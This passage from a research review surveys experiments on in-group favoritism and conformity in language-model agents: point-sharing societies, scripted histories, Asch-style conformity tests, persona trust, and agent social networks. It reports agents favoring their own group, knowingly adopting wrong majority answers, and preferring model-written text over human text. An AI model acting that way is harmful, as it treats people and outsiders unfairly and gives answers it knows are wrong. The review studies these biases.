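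The specific names probably matter little. If every agent preferred the word "Kappa" to "Tilon", the Kappa agents would appear to favor their own group and the Tilon agents would appear to favor the other group, so the two effects would cancel out in the average. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested this directly in a different task by swapping the labels "Blue" and "Green", and the results stayed within 1% of the originals.

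Agents can also respond to a false label as if it were true. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* includes a test with false model names and concludes that the effect comes from the name shown in the prompt.

Lee's figures do not isolate the label effect, because the agents could also respond to their trust scores and memories. One example comes close to isolating it. A Qwen3 agent met two partners in consecutive turns and had the same trust score, 0.50, for both. It greeted the outsider neutrally and complimented the member of its own group.

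The existing records could provide a cleaner measure, because about half the agents in each run act before anyone has approached them, when their own trust scores have not yet changed. Twenty runs would supply about 200 such decisions per model. At Llama's compliment rate, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 12 points would be just large enough to detect. Smaller differences, such as OLMo's, would require more runs.

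*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* also cites studies that found favoritism in a single allocation, with no history to respond to. However, it attributes most of the large label effect to the agent giving up nothing when it allocates points.

### Group loyalty from human text

The bias likely comes from the human text in the models' training data, according to *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens's (2025) commentary on the work of Hu and colleagues.

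Hu and colleagues also found that the gaps grew much larger when they trained three families of models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 83% higher after "They are". Afterwards, they were 361% and 550% higher. This does not prove that ordinary training created the original gaps.

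Training could lead to a label effect in two ways. A model may have learned a general habit of group loyalty from stories about teams, parties and nations in its training text. Or it may recognize the minimal group experiment, which many textbooks describe along with its result, and act as the participants did. A general habit could affect any work in which agents see group names, while a remembered experiment might affect only tasks that resemble it.

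Barrie and Törnberg object that recall would look the same as genuine emergence. This objection applies even more strongly to the label effect than to the naming game, because many texts describe people favoring groups that an experimenter has just made up, while a model could have learned from few texts which of two letters a population would settle on.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is especially open to this objection. Its agents played schoolchildren who awarded points to anonymous others by choosing from a table, much as the boys did in 1971. These details give a model strong clues to the earlier study. The disappearance of the bias toward humans does not rule out recall, since later training to treat people fairly could override a remembered result.

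Lee's simulations resemble the original experiment less, because agents chose among everyday social actions and their groups had invented names. All six models still showed favoritism, which makes recall of that one famous experiment a less convincing explanation but is what we would expect from a general habit of loyalty. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral reply by writing "we are from rival groups", although the instructions did not mention any rivalry.

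When labels were visible, agents mentioned them in 7% to 31% of their stated reasons, depending on the model. Lee takes this as evidence that the agents reasoned deliberately about groups, but they had to write their action before their reason, so the reason may only justify a choice already made.

Lee also tested whether agents favored their group because they thought they had been instructed to. A different prompt told them that group cohesion could bring an advantage and that competition between groups mattered, which should have increased the bias if they were following instructions. Instead, the trust gap shrank in Qwen3, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. However, the last three gave compliments in 98% to 99% of turns under the new prompt, which left almost no room for a difference between the groups, so the result does not rule out instruction-following. Qwen3 also began to direct more gossip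 at outsiders, which it had hardly done before.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test for recall by changing how recognizable the experiment is. One version might ask an agent to divide computing time between jobs from two teams, with the same trade-offs as in the points task but none of its vocabulary. Another might name the minimal group experiment outright. Favoritism that appeared only in the second version would probably come from recall, while a general habit would be more likely if favoritism were equally strong in both. They could also ask the agent afterward what it thought the study was about, and check whether it showed more bias in runs where it guessed correctly.

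A further version could keep the matching tags but avoid calling them groups, such as by giving two agents even ticket numbers. If they favored each other just as much without the word "group", the cause would be a preference for similarity rather than anything the model had read about groups.

Training a model from scratch on text without group loyalty would most directly test where the bias comes from. Hu and colleagues considered training a set of such models too expensive, so they studied further training of existing models instead. Researchers would also have trouble finding enough such text, because group loyalty appears in so much of what people write.

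An easier option is to test agents where learned loyalty and imitation would lead to different behavior. Experimenters can give agents a false history in which members of both groups always gave more to the other group. An agent that imitated this history would begin to favor the other group, so continued favoritism toward its own group would come from the label or its training.

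## Language-model agents copy how their group behaves

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, by Yujiao Chen, reports the most direct test so far of whether language-model agents pick up group bias by copying. Chen gave agents invented histories in which their own group favored outsiders. Most agents followed the history, even when this meant favoring outsiders themselves. The experiments cover about 4,400 small societies, run on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic.

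### Ten rounds of sharing points

In the basic setup, each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society, and the agents knew one another only by handles from A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group. The program added each allocation to the logs of the three agents involved, along with their groups. For example, a Gold agent's log might show that A7 of the Blue team gave that agent 4 points and gave A2, another Blue, 6. After ten rounds, each agent's log held about thirty allocations.

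Each agent then made a series of test decisions, with no memory of the earlier ones. In each decision, it divided points between two candidates. The decisions came in pairs that differed in only one respect, such as whether the agent could see its log or the candidates' groups. Favoritism is the points given to the in-group candidate minus those given to the out-group candidate.

In the costless version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing either way. In the costly version, it could also keep points for itself.

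### Two subtractions

The label effect and the history effect are differences between matched decisions:

Label effect = favoritism with labels but no log − favoritism with neither

History effect = favoritism with labels and a log − favoritism with labels but no log

Favoritism should average zero when an agent sees neither labels nor a log. With that assumption, we can work out the levels behind the published differences for GPT-4.1 mini:

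| What the agent sees | Favoritism, costless version | Favoritism, costly version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor a log | 0 | 0 |
| Labels only | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| Labels and a log | 6.65 | 5.61 |

In the costless version, the label effect is 6.23 − 0 = 6.23 points and the history effect is 6.65 − 6.23 = 0.42. In the costly version, the label effect is 1.84 and the history effect is 5.61 − 1.84 = 3.77. The costless version alone would therefore suggest that the label accounts for nearly all of the combined effect. Lee's trust simulation could not separate the two effects.

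### What changes when giving has a cost

In the costless version, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points. When agents could keep points, the effect fell in all twelve, and the median dropped from about 6 points to about 2.

The large label effect came partly from the prompt's sentence about receiving nothing, which emphasized how little was at stake, and not only from the fact that agents lost nothing by giving points. Chen tested this by changing the prompt one phrase at a time. With the original wording, agents gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half of their decisions. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing reduced this to 25%, although agents still lost nothing by giving. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero.

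In the costly version, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models. Chen counts thirteen models in which it is positive and larger than the label effect, but that count appears to include GPT-6 Astra, whose history effect was 0.07 points. In the costless version, many models had little room for a history effect, because they gave 80% to 100% of the points to the in-group based on the label alone.

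Some of the growth in favoritism may come from agents giving away more points rather than from stronger bias. In the version where they could keep points, agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a log of others giving points away, nearly all the models kept less than 3. If an agent always gives its own group 80% of the points it gives away, its favoritism is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 when it gives away 3 points and 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 when it gives away 9. The history effect would be 3.6 points, about the same as for GPT-4.1 mini, even though the agent's preference between the groups had not changed. But giving away more points cannot by itself reverse the direction of favoritism, so tests in which the direction changes are better evidence of copying.

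### Longer histories, strangers and aliases

Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20. The history effect grew with the number of rounds and then leveled off. The label effect, which agents showed even without a log, stayed the same. The history effect reached its maximum after two rounds for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, but was still rising after ten for some models, including GPT-4.1 and o3.

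The effect also extended to newcomers. The agents read a new line in the log about two newcomers, one from each group, who had joined but not yet interacted with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini favored the newcomer from its own group by 3.49 points more when it had a history than when it saw only the labels. Because the newcomers had no past behavior to judge, the agents must have used the labels to apply what they had seen to them.

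Many agents also favored their own group when the labels were hidden. Their logs still listed each peer's handle and group, so an agent could recognize A3 as a fellow Gold. To test whether the favoritism depended on this recognition or reflected a lasting attachment, Chen gave the candidates fresh handles and left the log unchanged. Favoritism without labels then fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, the fresh handles made almost no difference in eleven of the fifteen. The agents therefore needed either a familiar handle or a label to connect a candidate with the history in their logs. Recognition is harder in larger societies, which may be why GPT-4.1 mini's history effect shrank from 5.95 points with two agents per group to 3.49 with nine.

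### Scripted histories

In the central experiment, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with invented logs. In one script each group favored itself, in another everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favored the other group. In a further script each group favored itself, except that the in-group candidate gave the agent only 0 to 2 points each time and the out-group candidate gave it 8 to 10. The agents then made costly decisions about familiar candidates whose labels were hidden. Positive numbers in the table mean that agents favored their own group.

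| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
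| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After the even history, favoritism was at most 1.6 points in all eighteen models. After the history in which their own group had favored the other group, agents on every model gave more to the outsider. In most models, this reversed favoritism was about as strong as ordinary favoritism.

### An answer to the training-data objection

The reversal counters Barrie and Törnberg's objection for this behavior. A model that was only recalling the minimal group experiment would favor its own group whatever the log contained, so the direction of the bias must have come from the logged history.

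The readiness to follow a history may still come from human text. *In Search of Machine Normativity* calls such a tendency an emulated regularity. People have reason to conform because others can reward them for it or punish them for standing out. A model trained on human writing can reproduce the habit even where nobody can reward or punish the model. Experiments support this account by showing that models already tend to follow the majority before they are trained to follow instructions. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), this later training reduced conformity in every model tested, sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with.

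People also seem to follow their group in such experiments. In *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016) had participants interact repeatedly in minimal groups. Favoritism rose or fell over time depending on how the groups initially stood in relation to each other, and the researchers attribute the change partly to norms that emerged during the interactions. *Egalitarian norms can deflate identity-bias link in real-life groups* cites a finding by Iacoviello and Spears that people believe they are expected to favor their own group, even a minimal one. Models may therefore have learned from human behavior that already included a good deal of conformity.

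### When an individual's record outweighs the group

In the script with the stingy insider and the generous outsider, how the agent had seen the groups behave conflicted with what it knew about the two candidates. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the outsider, but the four smallest (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini) favored the insider, who had given them almost nothing.

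Showing the labels led both models to give less weight to the candidates' past behavior, even though the information about that behavior was the same in both versions. When Chen showed the labels, GPT-4.1 went from favoring the generous outsider by 1.6 points to favoring the stingy insider by 0.5. GPT-4o went from favoring the outsider by 1.3 points to favoring the insider by 1.4.

### Copying, repaying or repeating

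Chen concludes that the agents conform to the group behavior they observe, but an agent could produce many of these results by repaying those who had been generous to it. If each group favors itself, insiders have been more generous to the agent than outsiders, so it would repay insiders. If its own group favors the other, insiders have given it little and outsiders may have given it more, though Chen does not specify how the other group behaves in this script. The stronger models' preference for the generous outsider also fits this explanation.

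Repaying individuals can't explain all of the favoritism, because the four smallest models favored an insider who had treated them badly, and most models favored newcomers who had never given anyone anything. An agent might still repay a whole group for the kindness of some of its members. To distinguish this from copying, a script could have both insiders and outsiders favor outsiders. The agent would then receive little from either group, so it would have no reason to favor outsiders as repayment, but it would favor them if it copied its own group.

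The agents might also just continue a pattern in their prompt, regardless of who did what. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this in a game where a model repeatedly picks one of ten buttons to earn rewards. When they filled the history with repeated choices of one button, a small version of Google's Gemma 2 chose that button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. A larger version did so only 14% of the time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models become more likely to repeat a software command after seeing it fail.

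Chen used two more scripts to help separate repetition from imitation. Both took the history in which each group favored itself, but one showed agents only their own past allocations and the other showed them only everyone else's. An agent that sees only its own allocations can repeat them but has nobody to imitate.

| Model | Favoritism after seeing only its own past | After seeing only others' behavior |
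|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.07 | 4.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.54 | 2.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.33 | 8.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.23 | 4.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.61 | 3.63 |

Others' behavior influenced ten of the fifteen OpenAI models and all three Claude models more than their own past did. The agent's own past mattered more in GPT-5.2 and the four smallest models. GPT-6 Astra, the clearest case of imitation in the data, almost ignored its own record and followed the others. Most models showed strong favoritism in both conditions, so the history effect in live play probably combines imitation with consistency. These scripts also don't show whether agents copy their own group more readily than the other group, a question that *LLMs Trust Their Own* examines.

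### Conformity in other experiments

The agents in these societies had to decide how much to give each candidate, a question with no correct answer. Models conform much less when the group is clearly wrong. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others unanimously give a wrong answer. None of the three models tested conformed to any meaningful extent when the prompt presented this as a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the conformity rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B rose from 0% to 83%, while the two Llama models stayed near zero. Some GPT-OSS responses stated the correct answer but still followed the group. A model can therefore act out conformity because it has learned what the experiment is supposed to show.

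Bose also ran a minimal group task with points, using groups based on Klee and Kandinsky. GPT-OSS refused to allocate points in 14% of trials when the prompt did not name the experiment, and in 24% when it did. Any measure of favoritism therefore covers only the trials in which the model allocated points, which may differ from the rest.

In a newer experiment, models followed a group more often when its answer was plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six leading models fill the blank in a sentence 100 times each. They then asked each model to choose between words, first alone and later with a made-up report that other participants had all chosen the word it liked less. When the model had sometimes used that word itself, a report of ten participants made it choose the word 49 percentage points more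 often on average. The increase was 30 points for an unused word with nearly the same meaning as the model's favorite, and zero for one with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding participants to the report made a difference only up to about five.

An agent could plausibly give more to either of two similar strangers, so these results suggest that group allocations are especially open to conformity. They also suggest that a bias could spread more easily in small steps than in one large one, since each small step would stay close to what the agent might have done anyway.

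Models may conform to gain acceptance as well as to be accurate. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), each model voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room after being told that others preferred the fruit it had not favored. Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but conformed strongly when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review.

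The same researchers tested whether a meaningless tag could carry influence from one speaker to another. The model read a record of past meetings in which others had supported a speaker in a green shirt. A different speaker then expressed an opinion, wearing either a green shirt or a yellow one. In three of the six models, the green shirt made this speaker more persuasive. Two models never conformed in either case, and one tended to conform more when the shirt was yellow. The effect is weaker than the history effect on strangers in Chen's societies, but it shows the same process, in which the model applies what it has learned about one individual to another with the same tag.

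*NormGym* (2026) offers evidence that agents don't easily learn from others. Its agents form beliefs about a community's norm while interacting with the community's members. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One model observed 173 moves that contradicted its belief but corrected the belief only after breaking the norm itself. In Chen's logs, by contrast, each entry listed the groups and the points side by side, which probably made the pattern much easier to notice. Agents that have to infer the pattern from scattered events might copy less.

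### Betrayal by one's own group

If agents follow what their group does, mistreatment by the group should change how they treat it. Chen wrote continuations in which two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Agents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group. The in-group rating minus the out-group rating fell by 3 to 9 points and became negative in every OpenAI model. In twelve of the fifteen, agents also gave far fewer points to members of their group who had not led the attack. They mostly kept those points for themselves instead of giving them to outsiders.

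Chen then compared four endings. Either nothing happened, the two attackers apologized, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra responded as follows, fifteen neutral rounds after the attacks ended:

| What followed the attacks | In-group rating minus out-group rating | Favoritism toward own group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.3 | 2.3 |
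| Apology | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Return of the points | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | 1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best in fourteen of the fifteen models. It did not help the attackers. Agents running on the strong models still gave them almost nothing.

Chen argues that this supports the conformity account, because a reprimand shows what the group stands for. But the victim also learns from the reprimand that members who had gone along with the attacks now oppose them, so an agent that cared only about how it would be treated would also have reason to return. Contrary to a related prediction, agents did not become more generous to the group as a whole when a member won a prize and shared it with the group. Chen attributes this to agents inferring a norm from repeated behavior rather than from a single act. But a reprimand is also a single event, so the two results are consistent only if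 agents give more weight to an act by many members than to an act by one.

Agents' statements about loyalty poorly predicted their actions. In societies with three groups, no agent running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it would leave when another group attacked its own. When they could give up 3 of their 10 points to switch groups, all of them did.

In another experiment, agents moved to a new group in a scripted continuation, then divided points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. Agents favored the new group's label in fourteen of the fifteen models. They were therefore applying a rule like "help your own group" to whichever group they belonged to, rather than favoring Blues or Golds as such, as the agents in Jensen and Bornholdt's hierarchies did.

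### Wording and sample size

The size of the effects depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10 and GPT-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. The difference calculated above between GPT-4.1 mini's label and history effects therefore holds only for some wordings. But in the nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings tested. The reversal after a scripted history appeared in all fifteen OpenAI models under both wordings tested.

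The stronger models often gave every available point to one side, so gradual changes could not be measured. Chen therefore relies on the scripted histories and the GPT-4 models to explain how the effect works, but several of the GPT-4 models are the most sensitive to wording.

Each condition also had only four to eight societies, which is enough to detect a change from +9 to −9 points but leaves small differences between models uncertain. OpenAI made fifteen of the eighteen models. Chen repeated only some of the tests on the other three, which were Claude models and did not include Anthropic's most capable one.

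### Where the starting bias came from

In most of these societies, the label itself supplied the starting bias, since the agents had no log in the first round.

The design made this starting bias especially large in the later experiments. After the main comparison of models, Chen used the costless version for the ten live rounds and the costly version only for the test decisions. With a label effect of 9.57 points, as in GPT-5.6 Terra, an agent gives about 9.8 points to its own group and 0.2 to the other, so these agents' logs would have shown almost total favoritism from the first round. The agents then relied on those logs when giving had a cost, although the label alone would have produced a gap of only 2.25 points. The bias that seems to grow out of interaction may therefore be a learned response to labels, which the history carried over into decisions where it would otherwise have been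 weak.

The main comparison is better evidence that imitation can amplify a small bias, because its societies seem to have used the same version of the task throughout. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agent's favoritism in each round is the label effect L plus a fraction k of the favoritism it saw in the round before:

new favoritism = L + k × old favoritism

If k is less than 1, favoritism levels off at L/(1 − k). With GPT-4.1 mini's label effect of 1.84 and k set to two thirds, favoritism is 1.8 points in the first round, 3.1 in the second and 4.8 in the fifth, and it levels off at about 5.5. The measured total after ten rounds was 5.6, but I chose k to match that total, so the match does not confirm the calculation. The calculation also ignores the change in generosity, but it shows how copying could triple a small bias. If L is zero, favoritism stays at zero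 no matter how closely agents copy one another.

GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play and showed no favoritism even after twenty rounds of interaction. But after a scripted history in which each group favored itself, it favored its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also split the points evenly throughout live play, and it copied the scripted bias to almost the same extent. Both models were capable of group bias, but no agent in their own societies had given them an example to copy.

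Equal treatment at the start may not last in every setting. Flint and colleagues found that interaction could create a shared preference among agents that had been neutral individually. But in Chen's experiments, which tested group bias directly, the models that treated groups equally at the start continued to do so. The experiments don't show how many biased members it would take to make a society of such agents biased.

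Claude Opus 5.5 might be hard to get to favor its own group. It also began with even splits, and it copied its group when the group favored outsiders. But when each group favored itself, it favored its own by only 0.83 points. Chen suggests that some models have a built-in reluctance to favor their own side. Such a reluctance would limit what imitation can spread, even among agents that readily copy other behavior.

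## Whether language-model agents learn more readily from their own group

An agent that copies its group's behavior might copy anyone else's just as readily. In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, prejudice was strongest when agents copied mostly within their own groups, but the researchers had set how often agents did this. Language-model agents have no such setting, so to find out whether they learn more from their own group, experimenters have to give an agent the same message from an insider and from an outsider and compare the effects.

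### Seven wrong answers

*LLMs Trust Their Own* reports such a comparison, based on Asch's conformity experiment. A model first answers a multiple-choice question alone. If it answers correctly, it sees the question again in a new conversation, after seven scripted participants have all given the same wrong answer without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of trials in which the model switches to their answer.

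The prompt describes the groups in one or two sentences, and a label beside each answer shows the participant's group. Depending on the version, the groups are Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers tested twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks, including school science, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-length comparison. When the prompt mentioned no groups, the average conformity rate was 13.3%.

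| Groups | Own group gives the wrong answer | Other group gives it | Share of copying from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 80% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 70% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 60% |
| Blue and Green, reasoning first | 8.0% | 4.8% | 63% |

The last column uses these rates to estimate roughly how much of an agent's copying would come from its own group if it faced unanimous majorities from both groups equally often.

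The meaningless colors produced the largest gap, mostly because models resisted outsiders. A Green majority lowered a Blue model's conformity by 9.1 percentage points, while a Blue majority raised it by only 3.1. That looks more like out-group prejudice than special trust in the in-group. The unlabeled baseline may not be neutral, however, because models may have assumed its participants were human. The effect was much larger among people in a 1990 experiment that the researchers use for comparison. Their conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from their own group and fell to 8% when it came from the other.

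Because the majority was always wrong, ignoring outsiders made the models more accurate. The researchers therefore also had one of the seven participants give the correct answer. In Asch's experiment, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, a correct insider made almost no difference when the rest of the in-group was wrong. A correct outsider increased conformity to the wrong in-group majority from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of groups. This may be because a lone outsider makes the division between the groups more noticeable.

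Models might also treat a label as a sign of reliability. In a further test, the prompt described the participants as having or lacking a safety credential but did not say whether the model had one. Conformity was 19.6% when the wrong majority had the credential and 6.2% when it did not, so a label can affect conformity without shared membership. But perceived reliability can't easily explain the results for Blue and Green, since neither color suggests reliability.

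The effect may be smaller in current agents, which often reason before they act. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models of late 2026. The questions also had correct answers, unlike the division of points in Chen's societies. The experiment shows that models give more weight to their own group's answers, but not that they pick up favoritism from their own group more readily. Chen's scripted histories could test this if one group favored its own members, the other split points evenly, and the experimenter varied which group the agent belonged to.

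### Agents with similar personas

An agent in a working team may hear from both groups at once. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Truth or Tribe* with agents that each played a persona, a one-sentence description of a person. For each persona, a language model wrote six others, ranging in similarity from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1). Personas at 0.6 or above counted as the in-group, and those at 0.4 or below as the out-group.

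The agent answered a question alone, then saw two different answers in random order, one from an in-group peer and one from an out-group peer. It also saw both peers' personas before choosing a final answer. The table shows how often agents were wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, when one peer's persona was almost the same as the agent's and the other's was completely unrelated.

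| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the out-group peer right | Only the in-group peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 42.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.5% | 39.8% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.9% | 50.2% | 13.9% |

A correct answer from an outsider hardly helped GPT-4o and did not help DeepSeek-V3 at all, while one from an insider reduced errors sharply. The agents did not always side with their own group. GPT-4o was still right 58% of the time when the outsider was the only peer with the correct answer. The insider's advantage depended on how far apart the personas were. When one peer was "somewhat similar" to the agent and the other "somewhat different", GPT-4o's error rate was 27.1% with a correct insider and 28.1% with a correct outsider.

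Favoritism was generally weaker when the agent heard from only one peer. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from an insider and 30.8% when it came from an outsider. Across all the models and question sets in this test, the gap ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. As in the lone-ally experiment, group membership mattered more when the agent could compare the two groups directly.

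Lei and colleagues also removed the peers' personas and left their answers unchanged. The favoritism fell close to zero, so the personas must have caused it. But a persona, unlike an arbitrary tag, can suggest what someone knows. In an example from the paper, the agent is a software engineer, the insider is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the outsider is an artist who prefers intuition. An engineer might trust the data scientist on a technical question without any group loyalty.

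The cause would be perceived expertise if agents playing artists also trusted the data scientist more, and similarity if they trusted other artists more. Lei and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they averaged over many personas, which should partly cancel out differences in expertise. The agents might also have been acting out how such a person would behave. Prompting them to stay objective about facts and disregard any shared background reduced the bias.

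Across 57 exam subjects, GPT-4o tended to show more favoritism where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* likewise conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. If the same pattern holds for questions of fairness, which have no correct answer, agents may rely on their own group even more when answering them.

### Writing style as a tag

In these experiments, the prompt identified each agent's group. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models can treat people and models differently without this information. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions. The same models then chose between products, papers or films based on one human text and one model text. They saw each pair in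 both orders, and the prompt didn't identify who or what had written each text.

| Text written by GPT-4 | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

People preferred the human-written advertisements, so the models' strong preference for GPT-4's versions is probably particular to them and not a result of better writing. However, the human choices came from only 13 research assistants, and the gap between models and people did not always appear. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, models chose them 56% of the time and people 57%.

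A preference for a style can make a writer's origin work as a tag. Suppose two sellers offer equally good products, but only one uses a model to write its advertisements. If a purchasing agent chooses that seller 89% of the time, that seller makes about eight sales for every one the other makes. The agent does not need to know who wrote the advertisements or have a concept of groups. Style is visible in every message and tends to differ between people and models, so preferring the models' style has much the same effect as favoring models. If agents also find model-written advice more convincing, they may learn more from other agents than from people, though Laurito and colleagues tested only choices between items.

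This tag is not permanent, because a person can acquire it by having a model write the text. Laurito and colleagues warn that people who can't or won't pay for such help would lose out. Nor is the tag arbitrary in the sense required for spontaneous bias, since a model may favor the prose for its style without treating the writer as a member of its own group.

Style seems much less effective at separating one model from another. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to test whether models preferred their own writing. Some models write texts that all the models choose more often, and some choose model-written texts more often whichever model wrote them. After allowing for both, Żatuchin found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By comparison, the models chose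 GPT-4's product advertisements more often than humans did, by 41 to 59 points. The data could reliably reveal only an own-model preference of about 3.4 points or more. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

Other tasks may give different results. Jiannan Xu, a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland, found that models screening job applicants may favor résumés written by the same model over those written by people or competing models, according to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*.

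Naming the model families can lead models to favor their own, even if style alone does not. When the prompt included these names, the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* followed a wrong majority from their own family more than twice as often as one from GPT models. The experiments on names and on style used different models and tasks, so they do not show exactly how much the names add.

### Similar agents in social networks

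In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied agents outside the laboratory, where nobody scripts what they see. Their data cover about 32,000 agents and 7 million posts between April 2023 and May 2024 on Chirper.ai, a social network where every account is a language-model agent. Most agents start with a short "backstory" that describes their personality, then choose what to post and whom to follow.

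The agents showed homophily, the tendency for similar individuals to be connected. Hashemi and Macy converted each agent's posts into a list of numbers representing their content and compared the lists. Agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar to one another as to randomly chosen agents outside it.

This figure alone can't show whether agents chose similar partners or became similar to them. Suppose half the agents write about cats and half about space, and 80% of links in the final network connect agents with the same subject. The agents may have kept their subjects and chosen partners with the same subject 80% of the time. Or they may have chosen partners at random, so that half the links were mixed at first, and then one agent adopted the other's subject in 60% of the mixed pairs. This would also make 80% of the links match (50 + 0.6 × 50).

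Hashemi and Macy found that agents were already 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents when the connection formed, so later influence can't explain all of the similarity between connected agents. That similarity then grew about sixfold over a year. This also happened among 4,805 agents without backstories, so the growth did not depend on the initial descriptions.

Either result could have another cause. Agents on Chirper.ai can search for posts by keyword, so an agent that writes about cats may search for cats and follow the agents it finds, without preferring them to anyone else. Connected agents could also become more alike because the whole network is changing. Hashemi and Macy found that the agents' posts became easier to identify as machine-written over time, which may be a sign of this. To separate influence from a general trend, researchers would need to know whether unconnected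 agents became more alike at the same rate.

The underlying language models are another possible cause. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Chirper.ai ran its agents on different models. Two agents on the same model may write alike from the start, and a change to that model could alter both at once. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

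Political sorting was weaker among the agents than among people by one common measure, the assortativity coefficient. It is 0 when links ignore group membership and 1 when all links stay within groups. It was 0.13 for liberal and conservative agents, compared with 0.58 in a human network. The coefficient adjusts for unequal group sizes, which is necessary because with 1,678 liberal agents and 310 conservative ones, random links would connect agents on the same side about 74% of the time. But a separate measure of polarization was higher among the agents than among people.

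Studies of Moltbook, a newer and larger network for agents, differ on whether agents influence one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that individual agents barely adapted to those they interacted with and ignored community feedback. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and moved away from their stated personas. They also converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since an agent can adopt a community's customs while still writing about the same subjects.

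*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of agent communities to attraction rather than to members adapting. *AI-Gram* (2026) found that the conformity seen in reasoning tasks did not simply carry over to the pictures agents made on an image-sharing network.

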